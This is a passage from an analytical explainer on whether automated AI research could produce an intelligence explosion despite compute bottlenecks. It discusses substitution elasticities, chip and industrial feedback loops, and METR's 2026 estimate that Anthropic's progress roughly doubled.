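The ceiling of about six assumes that compute and labour matter equally today. A commenter on Forethought's note thinks this would be an astonishing coincidence, since compute has been growing much faster than labour. The commenter imagines a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee. An economist in that world who made the same assumption would conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers could work only a few times faster than Bob. But the actual staff of AI companies must already be working faster than Bob by a much larger factor.

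History gives this argument some force. At the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use, research compute would rise about a hundred-million-fold in 14 years, roughly the length of the deep-learning era, while research staff would rise about a hundred-thousand-fold. If the two inputs had equal weight at the start and ρ was −0.4 throughout, staff would now be much scarcer than compute. The weight on compute would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06, and the ceiling on progress would be over a thousand times today's pace.

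Spending by AI companies suggests the opposite. If labour were that scarce, a company could make faster progress by buying fewer chips and hiring more researchers, yet companies keep putting most of their research money into compute. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the ceiling is below three. Spending is an imperfect measure too, because there may be few good researchers left to hire at any price. Automated researchers would end that shortage, but it is unclear how much progress would follow before chips became the limit.

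Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and says the exact value within that range matters little until research labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That understates the difference, since once labour has grown a thousandfold, research would already be three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. Still, even at −0.2 it would move at ten times today's pace, which would be a dramatic change.

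He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute rising by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks and leans against an explosion, but he gives a similar outcome, five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, a chance of about 15 per cent, which falls within that range.

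Data might also run short. Current algorithms need huge numbers of examples, and collecting them for every kind of job could take years or decades. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Davidson argues that AI would first become superhuman at AI research and then invent algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. He expects data shortages to slow an explosion but not stop it. If compute is the limit, however, this doesn't help the wider argument, because it assumes that automated research inside the data centre has already succeeded.

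### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research, with no growth in compute. They vary the initial jump in the pace of software progress from 2-fold to 32-fold, r from 0.4 to 3.6, and the remaining room for software to improve before it reaches its limits from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

They think an explosion would be about 60 per cent likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely to compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gain from better software and more compute at recent rates. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, that is a little over one order of magnitude of effective compute. More than three years of progress would therefore be a gain of at least a few thousandfold, all of it from software.

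Many of the values they allow for r are below 1. Even with such a value, the initial jump can produce several years of progress in one year of a simulation. Their 60 per cent is therefore a forecast of fast progress, whether or not that progress sustains itself.

Of the three inputs, the least certain is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimated this by asking various people how far AI could improve on the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the answers. Davidson has since agreed with critics that the range should be much wider, which would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions.

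In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman, a research fellow there, and Davidson discuss Tillman's doubts about the estimate of the upper limit. The estimate relies on Chinchilla scaling, the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Under this rule, a smaller model can make up for its size by learning from more data. Taken to the extreme, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

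A honeybee has about a million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Researchers derived the rule from language models of ordinary proportions, and nobody knows whether it holds near such an extreme. If the real limit is much closer, an explosion would end sooner. That would have much less effect on the first few orders of magnitude, which are what the 60 per cent forecast covers.

### More researchers or better ones

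Models built on r usually measure all research labour in one unit, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the amount of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion needs a return above 1 on both, and the lower return determines how strongly progress accelerates.

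Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, both in logarithmic terms, and gets a return of 1.07. This means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling must make AI at least 2 times as efficient.

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He then estimates how research work is spread over short and long tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that previously only humans could do. The return on capability comes to 3.45, far above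 the threshold.

Both inputs to this calculation come from software and research tasks with known completion times. Real research includes work that is hard to time or grade, such as choosing a direction, so the 60 per cent figure may be too high. The result would still hold if the capability estimate were far off, but even a small error in the efficiency estimate could change it.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate one. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. When the simulations are ranked by that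 rate, no explosion occurred in the slowest fifth, and one occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

The model counts only inference compute, not training or experimental compute, so the 49 per cent describes a world in which researchers never have to wait for an experiment or for a new model to be trained. Tadepalli calculates that a return on efficiency about 6 per cent below his central estimate would be enough to prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's proposed correction for fixed compute would lower the return by about two-thirds.

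The model leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. It assumes that AI never automates research completely, so some tasks always remain for humans. And if AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at an existing task. The AI Futures Project expects much of the acceleration to come from that kind of judgement, which could also reduce the number of experiments needed.

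## The case that AI will expand its own compute supply

The arguments so far have assumed a fixed stock of chips, but the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some optimists expect AI to speed up that growth.

AI could get more computation out of each chip, help factories make more chips, or earn the money to buy them. In a chip-technology explosion, better algorithms and better chip designs would together drive a self-sustaining acceleration, using existing kinds of factory. In a full-stack explosion, AI would also expand the factories, the power supply and everything else chip production depends on.

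### More computation from each chip

This route requires AI to design chips that do more calculations per wafer or per watt. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

Even if AI cut the design stage from years to weeks, manufacturing and installation would still take months, and the new chips would only gradually come to supply most of the compute. Suppose the number of chips doubles in a year and each new chip does twice as much as an old one. Total compute triples, when it would have doubled with the old design, so a design twice as good gives 50 per cent more compute after a full year of production. One turn of this loop therefore takes a year or more, even if design is very fast.

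Thermodynamics limits how energy-efficient conventional chips can become. At room temperature, they must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat for each bit of information they erase. Today's chips use far more than this, so physics leaves plenty of room for improvement, though engineers may run out of practical ways to shrink and cool circuits long before they reach the limit.

### More chips from automated factories

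If AI could build and run factories, it could increase the number of chips as well as their quality. This would be part of an industrial explosion, in which machines produce more machines with little or no human labour.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast that could happen. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could do physical work too, because robots have mainly lacked good control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but someone had to program every motion. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, before counting electricity, repairs and the computing that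 controls it.

Binder then uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how quickly an economy could copy itself. The economy doubles in a year if its factories can replace everything that wears out in that year and also build a second set of factories, with nobody consuming any of the output. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots did the work, it could reinvest much more.

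Using US tables for 402 industries in 2017, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. The result hardly changes if robots and computer chips are ten times as expensive, because they are a small part of total output. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

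These figures describe industry in general, and US tables from 2017 are a weak guide to the most advanced AI chips, which mostly come from Taiwan. Compute would keep pace only if people or robots could build more chip factories about as easily as other factories. The doubling time also applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, and electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in the next two.

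He also expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that robot output doubles about every three years on average, and that a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That limit is roughly 30 times current output, so current output is about 17,000. At the average pace, growing from 17,000 to 10 million would take about 28 years. Production of newer kinds of robot may grow faster than the average, and Epoch AI expects the limit on gears to rise, but Binder's forecast still needs a sharp break from the trend.

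AI might start to speed up production before there are many robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe a first phase in which AI directs human workers, a second in which autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and a third in which manufacturing places individual atoms. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week, which would need technology very different from that of the 2017 factories in Binder's tables.

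Raw materials don't seem to limit growth early on. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output in Binder's model, so growth would slow little even if mining became much more expensive. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. The ultimate limits, energy and the heat that machines give off, are very distant. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), puts the world's current capacity at about 10^21 calculations per second and cites estimates that it could eventually reach 10^54. The larger figure is highly speculative, but even if it is a trillion times too high, it leaves room for many doublings.

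### More money for chips

AI can earn money for more compute only if people will pay for its work or it is promising enough that investors will pay in advance. A single company can turn higher income into more chips within months if chip factories have room for its order.

When chip factories are at full capacity, extra money mostly raises prices or takes chips away from other buyers. The world gets more compute only after someone builds another factory, so the loop slows to the pace of construction and meets the same physical limits. Spending is limited too, because a country can't keep raising the share of its output that it spends on chips. Eventually, chip spending can keep growing only if AI makes the whole economy grow.

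AI companies also collect only part of the value they create. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The value to users came to much more than the companies' revenue, so users may gain a great deal from AI without providing much money for new data centres.

### When the loops run together

Several weak feedback loops can reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other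 sectors produced infinite growth within six years. Real growth would remain finite, but the result suggests that even a little automation outside software could greatly increase it.

Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition that uses eight elasticities and has one term for the software loop and two for loops that run through the economy. In the table, ε(C→Y) is the percentage change in Y when C rises by 1 per cent and other inputs stay the same, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. Some letters have different meanings than in earlier formulas. The values are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

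| Elasticity | Input that rises by 1 per cent | Output that responds | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε(C→Ȧ) | AI capability, C | Pace of algorithmic improvement, Ȧ | 0.4 |
| ε(A→Ȧ) | Algorithmic efficiency already reached, A | Pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.5 |
| ε(A→C) | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 0.5 |
| ε(C→Y) | AI capability | Economic output or a company's income, Y | 0.5 |
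| ε(T→C) | Training compute, T | AI capability | 0.5 |
| ε(D→C) | Data, D | AI capability | 0.3 |
| ε(E→Ȧ) | Experimental compute, E | Pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.3 |
| ε(K→Ȧ) | Inference compute used for research, K | Pace of algorithmic improvement | 0.2 |

The terms are:

Core = ε(C→Ȧ) · ε(A→C) / [1 − ε(A→Ȧ)]

Indirect economic = ε(C→Y) · [ε(T→C) + ε(D→C)]

Direct economic = ε(C→Y) · ε(A→C) · [ε(E→Ȧ) + ε(K→Ȧ)] / [1 − ε(A→Ȧ)]

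Progress accelerates by itself if:

Core + Indirect economic + Direct economic > 1

Each term measures how much one loop eventually adds to capability when capability rises by 1 per cent. In the core loop, which is the software loop, the invented values mean that AI that is 1 per cent more capable improves algorithms 0.4 per cent faster. Past progress helps later progress in this example, so the eventual gain in efficiency is larger, at 0.4/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8 per cent. (If past progress made later progress harder in absolute terms, ε(A→Ȧ) would be negative and the eventual gain would be smaller than 0.4 per cent.) That 0.8 per cent gain raises capability by 0.8 · 0.5, or 0.4 per cent, so the core term is 0.4.

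In the indirect economic loop, the same 1 per cent rise in capability raises income by 0.5 per cent. The extra income pays for more training compute and data, which make the next model more capable. The term for this loop is 0.5 · (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.4.

In the direct economic loop, the extra income goes to research. More experiments and more AI researchers speed up algorithmic improvement by 0.5 · (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.25 per cent. Efficiency eventually rises by 0.25/0.5, or 0.5 per cent. Capability rises by half of that, or 0.25 per cent, so the term is 0.25.

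These loops could sustain an acceleration only if all three operated together. Their sum is 1.05, so each 1 per cent of extra capability leads to slightly more than another 1 per cent. If ε(C→Y) were 0.25 instead of 0.5, both economic terms would halve, the total would fall to about 0.73, and progress would gradually slow.

Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the full sum. The least certain number may be ε(C→Y) for the whole economy. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. If AI has little effect on output, the economy-wide terms are close to zero, though a single AI company's income could respond much more strongly.

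The condition also assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to income, and that the extra spending buys proportionally more of both. If chip factories were full, it would buy proportionally less compute. Better chip designs would let each dollar buy more calculations, but the condition has no separate term for them. Davidson and colleagues' network of research sectors is better suited to modelling that effect.

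An economy that only copies itself is exactly at the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth. If twice the compute produces twice the output, and twice the output adds compute twice as fast, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Binder's automated economy grows this way because he assumes no new technology. Any improvement in algorithms or chips would push it above the threshold. Copying a factory needs no new ideas, which may help explain why Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

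Restrepo reaches a more cautious conclusion. In his model, once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, output grows at the same rate as compute. Growth can continue indefinitely, even with a shrinking population, but it never explodes. However, he treats the growth of compute as given, so his result doesn't rule out an acceleration in which AI's output pays for the chips.

### Loops that take years to turn

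The main objection is that hardware loops are slow. A new chip factory takes years to build, and people have to grant permits, supply specialised machines and connect the power. Faster thinking shortens only some of these steps. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calibration partly because those loops are slow.

Ord argues that economists' models have neglected how long each turn of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. He shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each turn of a hardware loop takes two years, and the first three turns multiply compute by 10, 100 and 1,000, compute rises a millionfold in six years. That is faster than exponential growth, but compute is still finite, and it doesn't rise until the end of the second year. If the first turn took two years and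 each later turn took half as long as the one before, an infinite number of turns would fit into four years, so compute would head towards infinity even if each turn only doubled it.

The time between generations can't keep shrinking forever. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once that time reached its minimum. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the length of the development cycle limits the pace of progress once research is very productive. For hardware, the minimum time may be fairly long, because wafers need weeks of processing no matter how capable the designer is.

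The slowness of these loops is a good argument against sudden hardware explosions, but slow loops can still compound. Compute that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, and compute that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold. A loop that takes longer to complete each turn can delay acceleration, but its speed doesn't affect whether the condition for acceleration is met.

Slow hardware growth and fast software progress can also reinforce each other. In the invented example, the core loop has a strength of 0.4, so on a fixed stock of chips each round of gains would be smaller than the last. But the loop enlarges every gain that comes from new chips, turning 1 per cent of extra capability into 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² and so on, or about 1.7 per cent. The economic loops have a combined strength of 0.65, and 1.7 times 0.65 is about 1.1. Each new generation of hardware would therefore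 lead to a larger one, even though neither software nor spending could sustain the acceleration alone.

Binder partly answers the objection about people. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, he says, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This helps with tasks that more workers can speed up, but not much with permits, where legal processes or local opposition often cause the delay. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out, but he expects that competition between states and countries would keep governments from stopping it.

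### How much warning there would be

An acceleration that depended on new hardware would give more warning than one in software, because new factories and power plants take years to build and outsiders can see them going up. 80,000 Hours says a software explosion could unfold over months in a world that otherwise looked much the same. If the software explosion came first, the warning from new construction would come too late, because AI would already be far more capable by the time the factories opened.

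Even several years may be a short time for governments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that human decisions and institutional schedules would not speed up along with technology. It calculates that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times the output of an otherwise similar rival.

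The early stages could also be hard to recognise. Chip production already doubles roughly every year without AI running the factories, so a somewhat faster rise could look like an ordinary investment boom. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factories might employ more people for a while. A clearer sign would be each cycle of expansion getting shorter, for example if companies began to design chips in weeks or build factories in a few months.

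## Whether research labour can make up for scarce experiments

New chip factories take years to build, so for now much depends on how much progress extra researchers can get from the chips companies already have. Estimates from manufacturing and computer chess are a poor guide to this. More direct evidence comes from how AI companies have split their spending between staff and chips, and from what happened at Anthropic once AI took over much of its researchers' work.

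### What companies bought as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company could use compute in place of researchers, the more compute per employee it would have bought in response, while a company that needed the two in fixed proportions would hardly have changed the mix.

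If companies keep their costs as low as they can, the relationship is:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

K is experimental compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee rises about threefold, so the company's spending on compute falls relative to its spending on wages. If σ is 2, compute per employee rises a hundredfold, and spending on compute rises relative to spending on wages.

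Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58. As the price of compute fell, companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending grew. An elasticity that high would make compute and labour strong substitutes, with no ceiling on the progress that extra labour could bring.

They then assumed instead that what matters is how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. This number is x · K/T, where T is training compute and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the final one, x is 1,000. Each calculation became cheaper over the decade, but experiments grew so much that the price of one rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if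 experiments had no substitute. This assumption gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments are assumed to stay the same size or to grow with the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithms bring gains only at large scale, which favours the pessimistic assumption that experiments must grow. The optimistic assumption that they can stay the same size is favoured by Davidson's observation that progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became rarer.

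The pessimistic version also weakens Davidson's argument that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm improves the final training run and the experiments in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Automated researchers could still get around the limit if they were better than people at extrapolating from small runs, which would raise x.

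### What the spending data leave out

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI later estimated a very different split for OpenAI, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of research compute. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

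This is a serious problem for the estimate near zero, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. If K is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate depends only on whether, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices. They did not, but if companies were hiring as fast as they could, the result would be the same whatever the true value of σ.

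The other data are rough too. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the researchers partly guessed which chips each company used. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The next table shows how the estimates of σ change with the data and methods.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
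|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar, but in the last row, where compute prices are calculated differently, the optimistic estimate falls below one. With equal weights in the production function from the bottleneck argument, a σ of 0.89 caps progress at roughly 300 times today's pace. That cap would make little practical difference for a long time, but the drop in the estimate shows how much the finding of strong substitution depends on one uncertain price series.

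### Anthropic's doubled pace

These data end in 2024, when AI still did little of the research. Since then, AI has increased research labour much faster than companies could have by hiring, so Anthropic is a partial test of what happens when labour grows faster than compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this case.

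METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to a news site's summary of the assessment (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). These staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepts free use of AI models from the companies it works with but no payment (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

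Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

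The acceleration is also easier to see from inside Anthropic, where the unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the company's public models could make that argument.

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

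Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

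The finding most relevant to compute is that METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This would be strong evidence against the bottleneck view if outsiders could examine the analysis behind it, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, according to Mowshowitz.

The finding also doesn't show what would happen if the stock of chips were fixed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company may see no shortage of experiments because it expects to have several times as many chips next year.

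### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger change in research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps.

Effective compute grows through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must have supplied all the extra growth. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth. If total growth doubles from two units to four, algorithms now contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they must now be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration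 and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute contribute equally to better algorithms and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is one. The pace of improvement is then proportional to the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast with no extra experiments would take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs even more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10 times, meaning that researchers work as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside. This speedup would help far more than having ten times as many employees.

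This last adjustment could be much larger. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to sustain a given pace. After four months at 2.5 times the old pace, efficiency is 1.7 times what it would have been at the old pace. Research effort then has to be 2.5 · 1.7, or about 4.3, times its old-pace level, which requires 4.3², or about 19, times as much labour. After a full year, the labour multiple is about 170. If better algorithms also increase effective experimental compute in proportion, as Davidson argues, these multiples fall to about 11 and 32. Cotra's estimate therefore fits a few months of AI-driven acceleration better than a full year.

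Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. This is weak confirmation, because people judge their own productivity badly. When staff reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter reading of the claim, in which the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It called a gain of that size very unlikely.

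### How much of the credit belongs to chips

Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on its old path. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers suddenly produced many more ideas would have good reason to buy more chips to test them.

He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

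software progress = labour^0.55 · experimental compute^0.45

In this formula, an extra chip is worth more when there is more labour per chip. If AI triples effective labour, a company that can buy chips at a constant price should therefore keep adding them until its experimental compute has also tripled. Software progress then triples, with labour contributing a factor of 3^0.55, or 1.83, and compute a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.64. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%, however large the gain.

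Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of Tadepalli's article by an AI-written news site, divides the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR credited to AI, attributing 55 per cent of that portion to AI's effect on labour and 45 per cent to extra experiments. AI then accounts for 44 per cent of the whole acceleration, compute for 36 per cent, and other causes for 20 per cent. This is consistent with METR's confidence that training compute wasn't responsible, because experiments use separate compute.

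Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli's view. One Anthropic researcher described colleagues as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", and another said people could try ten ideas at once and see which worked. Testing ten ideas takes more chip time than testing one, unless each test is much smaller.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic would have to find the extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. In his formula, the 80 per cent is AI's share of the combined gain from labour and compute. If other causes still account for a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the whole would be about 64 per cent.

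That cost increase seems high for a company with years to plan, but less so for one trying to move chips within months. Suppose Anthropic had used 30 per cent of its compute for experiments. To run 2.5 times as many without adding compute, it would have had to raise that share to 75 per cent, leaving little for customers. Tadepalli's argument requires experimental compute to have grown faster than before. Fourfold growth in total spending doesn't show whether it did, and Anthropic has not published a history of its experimental compute.

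How much faster researchers must be working depends heavily on the assumptions. The table leaves out the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Labour needed for software progress 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: equal weights, no extra experiments | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| Greenblatt's weights, no extra experiments | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.71, no extra experiments | 11 times | 22 times |
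| Tadepalli: experimental compute grows with labour | 2.5 times | 3 times |

The third row uses the elasticity from US manufacturing, which the bottleneck argument relies on. That elasticity fits the staff's report of a 12-fold gain about as well as Cotra's explanation does. A doubling of progress at Anthropic is therefore compatible both with a ceiling of about six times today's pace and with no ceiling. Distinguishing between these two possibilities would require knowing how much labour had really increased and how many more experiments the company was running.

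The distinction between AI and compute also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses a threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than more compute, is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the company's models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold in July.

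If Tadepalli is right, one can still say that AI caused the extra experiments, since nobody would have wanted them without it. But with a fixed stock of chips, those experiments would not have happened, and the same AI would have produced a smaller acceleration.

### Why a doubling need not sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate of the self-improvement loop in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment. By their estimate, the loop sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point, based on the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 points, so the loop has 0.6 of the strength it needs.

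The 9 per cent figure holds only if a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity makes research four times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights and no extra experiments, four times the labour would make research only 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Spread over 16 points, that is about 5 per cent per point, or a third of the threshold.

A loop well below the threshold can double the pace of progress, so METR's finding of a doubled pace does not show that Anthropic has since crossed the threshold. Suppose each point of progress leads to another half point through AI's help with research. That half point leads to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Every point that comes from hiring staff or adding chips eventually becomes two points, so progress runs at twice the pace it would have had without AI. It then stays at that pace instead of accelerating.

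A loop of strength s eventually speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The next table gives the loop strength implied by METR's estimates, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration and that its full effect has already appeared.

| METR's estimate of the speed-up | Strength of the loop | Research gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 0.29 | 4 per cent |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 0.47 | 7 per cent |
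| 2.8 (top of the 95 per cent interval) | 0.64 | 10 per cent |

METR's central estimate thus agrees fairly well with the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from entirely different data, and both are below 15 per cent. If AI caused only 44 per cent of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the strength from labour alone falls to about 0.28.

The table could understate the loop. Faster research takes time to produce better models, so the full effect of today's AI may not have appeared yet. METR's baseline period also included some AI assistance, so comparisons with it miss part of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

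Cotra's warning that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year depends on the gain from AI continuing to compound. If the feedback loop stays as weak as the table implies, the pace of progress should level off. The loop would seem to be stronger than that, or still strengthening, if the pace keeps rising over the next year while experimental compute grows no faster than before.

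### Whether Anthropic is typical

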